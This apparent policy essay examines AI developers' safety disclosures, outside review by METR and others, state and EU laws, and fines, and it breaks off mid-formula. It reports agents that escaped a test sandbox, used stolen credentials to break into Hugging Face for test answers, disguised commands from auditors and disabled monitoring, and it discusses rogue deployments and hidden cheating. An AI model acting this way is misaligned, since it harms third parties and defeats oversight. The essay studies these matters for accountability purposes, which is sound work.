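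The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI was protecting third parties, because an AI agent that acts without permission can damage the customer's own files and accounts. Even a purely selfish company may cancel a product that would drive customers away. The cancellation shows that OpenAI was willing to act on a bad test result, but the account of that result comes from OpenAI itself.

### How customers, investors and insurers have reacted

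No published study appears to measure the causal effect of an AI danger rating on sales, share prices or insurance terms. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when they announced the restrictions of spring and summer 2026, so economists could not calculate abnormal returns for them as Hamilton did for polluting companies. Shares in larger companies such as Google and Microsoft react to many other things, and a safety rating often comes out alongside the benchmark results that make a model attractive. Surveys would not fill the gap because they record intentions rather than purchases.

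Prices and access show that a danger warning did not make the models unsellable. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 cost about twice as much as Anthropic's previous flagship, even though it refused questions about security, biology and chemistry. The subscription limits suggest that many people wanted it anyway. Anthropic also extended the restricted program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. None of this shows that the warning increased demand, since Fable 5 was better at office work and software engineering, and customers might have bought as much or more without the warning.

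Insurers could provide better evidence because they price expected losses. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some business policies, but they were reacting to AI in general. It would be much more informative if insurers charged higher premiums to companies that use a model rated Critical than to similar companies that use one rated High.

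Researchers might eventually separate the effect of a rating from the effect of capability, as Duong and Scott did for cars by using changes in the award rules. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its safety framework. If the new rules moved an existing model from one level to another, researchers could compare its sales before and after with those of models whose ratings stayed the same. They would need several such changes to learn much, because any one could coincide with a price cut or a rival's launch.

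### Telling investors and regulators different things

A developer can give investors and regulators the same capability scores and still leave them with different impressions. It can tell everyone that a model is extremely capable and that its safeguards work well. Investors may pay more attention to the capability, and regulators to the safeguards. In the terms used for chemicals and cars, the developer can overstate the hazard while understating the risk.

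OpenAI's statements about Astra show how one result can serve as both a warning and a selling point. On September 1, OpenAI cited the model's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, as evidence that it was dangerous. OpenAI also warned of possible contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Two days later, its launch page presented the same score as a selling point. Readers who saw only the launch page had more reason to be impressed than those who knew about the possible contamination.

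Claims about safeguards leave more room for understatement. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would have a

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI has other layers of protection, including filters and account monitoring, so this is not the chance of a successful attack. It does show why a regulator would need to know how the layers perform together against someone who keeps trying.

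Anthropic's position also changed as its safeguards did. In April it treated Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release, by June it was selling a protected version, and in August it said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the measures in a 186-page report. These positions are consistent if the safeguards improved as much as Anthropic believed. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview's hacking ability cannot show whether they did.

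Outsiders can at least compare the claims a company makes in public documents. Both companies also take part in a voluntary federal review, but Axios reported in August that the review's details had not been made public. Outsiders therefore can't compare what a developer says there with what it tells investors. Shareholders in a listed company can sue over misleading statements, but that mainly deters specific claims that someone could prove false. A company can still hint to investors that its next model will be astonishing while telling officials that its current one is under control.

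## What outside reviewers add to AI developers' reports

The public can judge a developer only by what it publishes, but some outside reviewers have also seen unpublished test results and internal documents. They have found errors and weak arguments that nobody could have spotted in the public version. However, they need the developer's permission and usually work under a contract that lets the developer remove sensitive details from their findings.

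### Four ways to examine a developer

In the simplest arrangement, an outside reviewer tests a finished model, as Irregular did with GPT-6 Astra and as METR did in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A reviewer can also examine the developer's written argument that its risks are acceptable, or work inside the company for weeks or months. Government bodies such as AISI run their own tests, by agreement with the developer.

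*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the public rarely sees the contracts behind such work. METR has described its terms in unusual detail, so the first three rows below are based on them.

| | Access | Who pays | Who may publish | Who controls redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | The model, often shortly before release | METR's donors; developers supply free use of their models | METR, though some past reports needed the developer's approval | The developer, where it had to approve the report |
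| Reviewing a written argument | The developer's report, sometimes with unpublished evidence | As above | METR, but Anthropic could veto publication under the older terms | Anthropic |
| Working inside the company | At Anthropic, internal tools and data | As above | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Anthropic, within agreed categories |
| Government testing | Varies; may include early versions and security information | Taxpayers | AISI has published many results; full terms are rarely public | Rarely public |

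Tests of a finished model miss a lot. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that the danger depends partly on how well the developer monitors it. A model may also recognize a test and behave differently from usual. Apollo argues that tests of finished models could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

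### METR's review of the February 2026 report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that a model able to do research by itself could greatly speed up AI progress or the development of weapons. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Anthropic treated AI research as an early sign of what a model could do in other fields, and concluded that the risk was low there too.

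Anthropic's tests could no longer settle the first step, because its models had reached the top of the scale on most of them. So the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how much the survey's results depended on how Anthropic asked the questions.

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of how it followed up with respondents, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research. METR also had material from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic also sent METR examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes.

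METR raised nine objections. It called an objection "significant" if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion.

| Objection | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The survey's lowest possible answer was too broad | Significant |
| Employees may be poor judges of what AI can do for their work | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous research | Significant |
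| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a "no" | Significant (original version only) |
| Following up with some employees could have pushed them toward reassuring answers | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| The report left the word "modest" out of its description of a question | Minor (original version only) |

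The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey would have produced the same result whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40% or 1%, though only the 1% estimate would support a claim of very low risk.

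Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer, which Anthropic had disclosed in the model's system card. Anthropic contacted the five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only the company's summaries of those conversations.

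METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and there were no credible reports of the model doing so in months of public use. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. This is a serious criticism, because months of public use could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

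On April 27, METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review. In the original, METR assessed the report as it stood. In the updated version, METR dropped its objections about the missing answer and the word "modest", because it expected Anthropic to correct both, but kept the other seven objections. METR recommends that readers use the original.

The corrections were small, but outsiders could not have asked for them, since they did not know that an answer was missing or how Anthropic had worded the survey. Although the review was unflattering, Anthropic did not use its right to veto it or to redact sensitive information.

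The review took nine weeks, from March 6 to publication on May 8. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not apply to. A slow review can improve the next report, but it comes too late to affect a decision about the model it covers.

### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered companies instead of individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also supplied unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential details could be made public, and then wrote a public report that did not need any company's approval.

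METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This is only partly reassuring, because METR decided what counted as important and acknowledges that companies removed interesting supporting details without a note there.

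METR also let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their confidential information. If six companies had joined and two had left after reading their private reports, the public report would have looked the same as if only four had taken part. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out. A company with a bad result could leave and look like one that never joined, just as a firm that hides a bad result in Polinsky and Shavell's model looks like one that never tested.

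Other compromises affected the wording. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It explains that it needs good working relationships with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing compromises that most readers would never have discovered.

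### Reviewers inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work under this arrangement. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some details could help malicious users and some, such as information about computing power and training, were commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the withheld information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

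EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports that Anthropic has no veto.

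Anthropic can still require redactions in categories of sensitive information agreed in advance, and it decides which passages fall into them. A broad reading of "commercially sensitive" could let it remove much of the evidence about how capable its models are. METR has some protection because it is allowed to say that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material.

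OpenAI followed a month later, naming Apollo, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and the research organization Transluce as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Altman had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's pledge.

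The assessors have limited tasks and little time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six studies whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo won the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because a reader who doesn't know what a reviewer couldn't examine may mistake a narrow finding for general approval.

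### More access but more redactions

METR's review of Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August, shows the value and the drawbacks of deeper access. Anthropic now rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report, notes that the company had noticeably less conviction than before. Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, though not yet twofold, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

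In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On the same day, METR published a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

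| | Review of the February report | Review of the August report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's claim | Very low risk | Low risk |
| METR's view | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate | Agreed, but thought an early warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |
| Unpublished evidence | A supplementary document and answers to questions | A private version of the report and extensive internal data |
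| Anthropic's rights | Veto and redaction | Redaction |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative for the companion study |

Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since rivals would value details of how a company accelerates its research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

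The February review is easier for outsiders to check. Readers can see for themselves why a survey answer of "below 50%" doesn't establish a very low risk. In November, they had to rely much more on METR's judgment. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another qualified reviewer might have read it differently. Giving a second organization the same access would help, even if neither could publish the details.

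In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outside evaluators can yet "verify" or "audit" claims about losing control of AI, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk. A financial auditor can keep a client's records confidential because accountants broadly agree on how to read them. Without similar agreement about AI, it is especially important to publish the evidence so that other researchers can challenge the interpretation. Cotra works at METR but was expressing a personal view.

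Even reviews of the same document can have different terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report for METR. They saw Anthropic's internal version of the report but none of the supporting data. They had started under the older terms, so Anthropic could still veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions, though METR changed some wording after the company's comments. A reader who knew only that METR had "reviewed the August report" would not realize that it had seen much more evidence for one section than for the other.

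### Testing by governments

A government institute such as AISI does not need donations or a developer's fees, and it can see classified information about threats. Its tests can provide strong evidence, as when AISI's results on a simulated company network supported OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra. But AISI's access to new models depends on the developer's consent.

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes how quickly outside reviewers' access to models can change. In 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information, and had changed its defenses because of their findings. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had not let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI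 could still find problems in a later test, but it had lost the chance to suggest improvements before launch.

Weeks earlier, AISI had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Of these actions, 17 involved the previous model, Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project, but a person rejected it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards, so the test did not represent normal use.

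Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI. It had paused some outside cyber tests while it improved containment, and only selected American organizations could use the model. But AISI had tested Mythos 5, which was also restricted to American organizations. Whatever the reason, AISI published bad news about one model and did not get to test the next one before release. Other reviewers might conclude that they could lose access by publishing bad news, even if Anthropic never intended that.

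### What each level of assurance would show

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company provides and examines the whole company.

| Level | What an auditor could conclude | Is it feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A particular AI system has certain properties, provided that the company's information is correct | Yes, the best practice as of January 2026 |
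| AAL-2 | The company's claims and its wider handling of risk hold up against more unpublished evidence, with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The same across the company's systems and procedures, with few unchecked assumptions | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet |

METR's review of the February report seems closest to AAL-1, since METR had to accept Anthropic's summaries of the conversations with employees. METR's work inside Anthropic looks more like AAL-2. Neither could establish that Anthropic had shown METR everything relevant, so a favorable review does not prove that nothing was hidden.

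Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, which might happen within days for a new model. They recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for lenient reviewers, and a body to oversee the auditors. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could benefit from more demand for audits. But the proposed rules would also restrict those organizations, so self-interest is a less convincing explanation for the proposal.

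### How independent can a guest be?

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of leading developers, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because the free use is worth a great deal of money, METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could expel a reviewer it disliked. METR also lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor, to whom Anthropic has compared its evaluators.

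The objection about expulsion is stronger than the one about money. In August 2026, METR reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably pay for much of its model use, but it could not buy access to unreleased models or internal records. Donations free METR from relying on developers' fees, much as central payment did for the auditors in Gujarat, but AI developers still choose their reviewers.

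METR's record is better than Gyges's verdict suggests. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and suggested that the company's models had crossed a warning threshold. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic is unlikely to have done either. But METR accepted the company's main conclusion in both reviews of automated research, so those reviews do not show what METR would do if it thought a model was too dangerous to release.

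A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a developer's claim of low risk is correct, and that any reviewer would endorse a correct claim 95% of the time. If an independent reviewer would endorse a false claim 20% of the time, an endorsement raises the chance that the claim is correct to

(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 95%.

If fear of losing access made the reviewer endorse 60% of false claims, an endorsed claim would have only about an 86% chance of being true. These percentages are invented. A dependent reviewer's approval still removes some doubt, but much less than an independent reviewer's would.

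There are also too few reviewers. Gyges reports that METR has about 35 employees. Placing teams of six at all four companies in its Frontier Risk Report would take 24 of them. Reviewers' expertise is narrow too. METR did not review the chemical and biological sections of Anthropic's February report, and said it lacked the expertise to compare automation in those fields with automation in AI research. Anthropic has since brought in SecureBio, but one specialist organization cannot examine every developer in depth.

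The companies that admit reviewers may not be typical. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which gave the Future of Life Institute little to assess, were not among the four companies in METR's report. A developer that expects a bad review can decline to take part, unless a law requires an audit. Reviewers could discourage such refusals by publishing a list of the companies they invited, including those that declined or withdrew.

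## Laws, penalties and protected disclosure for AI developers

Developers can refuse outside review, but the law now requires them to disclose some of what they know. California has required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments since January 2026, and EU officials have been able to fine them since August 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027. The American fines are tiny compared with the cost of a delay. Lawsuits, employees who speak up and liability to shareholders probably give developers stronger reasons to be honest.

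### What the laws require

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set capability thresholds and what they do when a model crosses one. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can do this in a system card. A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

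The RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat most of these duties. The main differences are in timing, audits and fines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Takes effect January 2027; framework and audit duties start January 2028 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
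| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Outside checks | No required audit | No required audit | Yearly audit | Officials may test the model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | The EU's AI Office |

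In all three states the deadline is 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Illinois's audit rule is the first of its kind in the United States. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the trial there, so an auditor may be lenient in the hope of being hired again. The auditor must check whether the developer obeyed the law but doesn't have to retest the model.

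The EU's rules are stricter than SB 53 and the RAISE Act because they let officials evaluate a model themselves if the developer's documents are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can demand these documents and fine the developer for incomplete or misleading answers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that these powers cover the most advanced models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes amendments that postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI until at least December 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the amendments left the August date for general-purpose models unchanged.

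A developer can show that it complies with the EU rules by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most advanced models. The office can therefore see details that a public system card leaves out.

### When a true score is misleading

The three state laws forbid "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists this exemption among the changes legislators made to the bill. The exemption protects honest mistakes, which seems fair while testing methods are still immature.

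The good-faith exemption makes the ban much weaker against poor elicitation, because a developer that never ran a better test could say that it had reported everything it knew. It could hardly claim good faith if it had published a score of 5% knowing that a better test had produced 100%. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against running the better test, for the same reason that compulsory disclosure can discourage testing in general.

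Developers may also redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator who later suspects that a developer hid something can ask for that version.

### How the fines compare with the cost of a delay

A developer that cares only about money will hide a bad result if

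G > p × F,

where G is what it gains by hiding the result, p is the chance of exposure and F is the fine. The auditors in Gujarat faced a similar choice.

Anthropic's revenue gives a sense of scale. (Nothing here implies that Anthropic has hidden a result.) Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose that disclosing a hazard would cause a delay that cost 1% of one week's revenue, or about $13 million. If the chance of detection is 50%, the expected fine for one violation of SB 53 is

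0.5 × $1 million = $500,000.

The gain from hiding the hazard is about 26 times as large. Anthropic earns $500,000 in about four minutes at its third-quarter rate. Even if the fine were certain, it would cost far less than the delay.

The $13 million in revenue overstates what a developer would lose from a delay, because the delay also saves some costs and some customers will buy later. Even if only 40% of it were lost profit, the gain from avoiding the delay would still be about ten times the expected fine. The attorney general could charge several violations, but at a 50% chance of detection it would take 27 for the expected fine to exceed $13 million.

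Legislators originally considered larger fines. California's analysis records that the maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a tenfold cut in New York, where the maximum had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Only New York's original $30 million maximum would have been enough in this example, since half of it is $15 million.

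At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. Even a 1% chance of that fine, an expected loss of about $20 million, would outweigh $13 million. The maximum would be lower for a company growing this fast, because it is based on revenue in the previous financial year. The AI Office could also impose a smaller fine, and it has only just begun to enforce the rules.

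Exposure can cost a developer much more than the fine. With L for the cost of lawsuits and T for the cost of lost trust, hiding a hazard fails to pay if

p × (F + L + T) > G.

If the chance of exposure is 50%, lawsuits and lost trust together need to cost only about $25 million, or 2% of a week's revenue. The required loss rises quickly as exposure becomes less likely.

| Chance of exposure | Total loss needed to outweigh a $13 million gain |
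|---|---|
| 100% | $13 million |
| 50% | $26 million |
| 10% | $131 million |
| 1% | $1.3 billion |

An invented score might belong near the top of this table and weak elicitation near the bottom. Only the extra loss from being caught counts, because a developer that disclosed the same hazard would also lose some customers and face some lawsuits.

Lawsuits are a realistic threat. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). Most of the harm in such cases falls on users, who know which product they used, but a victim of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used, and so may have nobody to sue.

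### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026) explains the allegation in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign the model a tier from one to three for each. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers.

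OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It said its older Preparedness Framework, under which it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, was still the basis of its approach, and that the newer document showed how its practices matched particular legal requirements. The Midas Project objects that the older framework includes no assessment for loss of control.

Anyone can confirm from the system cards that the tiers are missing, but the Midas Project's conclusion about the law is an argument, not a ruling, though it seems fairly strong. If OpenAI assigned tiers without publishing them, it appears to have left out results that SB 53 requires it to summarize. If it assigned none, it appears not to have followed its own framework. OpenAI could answer that its Preparedness ratings are the same assessment under another name. That argument might work for cyber and biological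 risks but would be harder to make for loss of control.

If a court counted one violation for each of the three releases, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million. The dispute also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is much harder to break than a precise one. As Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, points out, SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules and requires only that they follow them.

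### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It switched off the filters that normally block hacking and ran the models as many separate agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw and then, according to KQED, moved from machine to machine in OpenAI's research network until they reached one that was online. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in, partly with stolen credentials.

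METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. Citing their report, Hochberg (2026) writes in *Fixed or just hidden?* that about 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board inside OpenAI and that about 700 joined the attack. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets.

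OpenAI did not realize that the attackers were its own agents until Hugging Face made the break-in public on July 16. OpenAI published its own account five days later. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it may have had no legal duty to do so. The three state laws define a reportable incident in the same way, although only California's was in force at the time. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

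In July, Arnold and Llerena thought that deception was arguable and that an increased risk of catastrophe was harder to establish. The later investigation somewhat strengthens the case for deception. It found that agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts examined because they wrongly believed that someone would audit them. But OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors used, so a court could still conclude that the agents did not subvert its monitoring.

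Even a required report would contain little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. California's reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly gets more time, and one that never notices an escape never has to report it. New York could improve reporting without passing another law, because the RAISE Act lets officials write rules and consider requiring more information after an incident.

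### California's complaint against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state still has to prove the allegations in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

| Subject | What OpenAI has said | What California alleges |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | Its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face | The attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment |
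| Earlier warnings | It became aware of the attack through Hugging Face | It ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped |
| Other incidents | By the state's account, it admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing | It refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about |
| Safety assurances | It has made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack | Its promises of secure test environments and robust monitoring were misleading |

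Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

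If the two figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public had heard about at most a third of the incidents. This does not prove that OpenAI deceived anyone, since some of the others may have been trivial or still under investigation, and the reporting laws probably did not cover most of them. But anyone who relied on OpenAI's public statements would have greatly underestimated how often it loses control of its agents. The allegation about safety assurances will be harder to prove, because it depends partly on what OpenAI knew when it gave them. Internal documents could settle that question, much as they did for DuPont's blood tests.

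Bonta's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, which are older and broader than SB 53. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would equal SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation, so the total depends on how the court counts them. The state also asks the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

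Taking away the profit from hiding a hazard doesn't fully deter a developer that might not get caught. If a developer could make $13 million by hiding a hazard and had a 50% chance of getting caught, it would keep the money half the time. To make hiding the hazard unprofitable on average, a court would have to take the $13 million and add a fine of more than $13 million.

### Lighter penalties for self-reporting

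Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that a government can encourage violators to come forward without weakening deterrence. A violator who faces a 50% chance of a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $500,000. If the government charges slightly less than this to anyone who confesses, violators do better by confessing, but breaking the law costs them almost as much as before. Investigators can then spend their time on other cases. The EPA's 1991 audit program for chemical companies worked on a similar principle.

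This reasoning assumes that the fine is the main cost of confessing. Suppose a confession also costs a developer an amount C in lost sales and lawsuits, and that it would lose the same amount if investigators exposed it. Even if the government waives the fine completely, the developer will confess only if

C < p × (F + C).

If the chance of detection is 50% and the fine is $1 million, an amnesty makes disclosure worthwhile only for a developer that expects to lose less than $1 million in sales by disclosing. An amnesty from SB 53's fine would therefore do little to persuade a developer that expected to lose $13 million. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act explicitly reduces the fine for self-reporting, though courts must consider how severe a violation was.

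Confidentiality can help by reducing C. Incident reports under the three state laws are exempt from public-records requests, and officials will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027 in California. That should make developers more willing to report, but customers will not learn which developer had an incident and so cannot favor safer developers.

The California lawsuit could make developers more or less willing to disclose hazards. Boone notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's own statement that internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Another developer might conclude that admitting such problems gives prosecutors evidence. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so staying silent is not safe either. If a court gave clear credit for voluntary disclosures, developers could more easily see that disclosure is the safer choice.

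### When penalties encourage concealment

Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, warns that a penalty can make misbehavior harder to see without reducing it. His model concerns AI systems in training, not companies. A developer withholds the reward whenever a monitor catches the system cheating. If the monitor catches open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with probability d_K, and concealment costs c, the system does better by concealing its cheating when

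d_O − d_K > c.

Unless the monitor catches nearly all concealed cheating, the system then switches from open to concealed cheating on tasks it doesn't expect to solve honestly. The developer sees fewer violations and may wrongly conclude that the penalty worked.

The model is a useful analogy for companies, but only an analogy, because they respond to incentives for different reasons. Suppose a regulator would catch an invented score 80% of the time and a deliberately weak test 10% of the time, and that either would save the developer $13 million. A $20 million fine for either would deter invented scores, because the expected fine would be $16 million. The expected fine for a weak test would be only $2 million, so a dishonest developer would switch to weak tests.

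The regulator could raise the fine above $131 million, but only if it never punished honest developers by mistake. Hochberg shows that a fine discourages concealed cheating only when the monitor flags it more often than honest behavior. If the regulator also mistook 8% of honest tests for deliberately weak ones, the fine would have to satisfy

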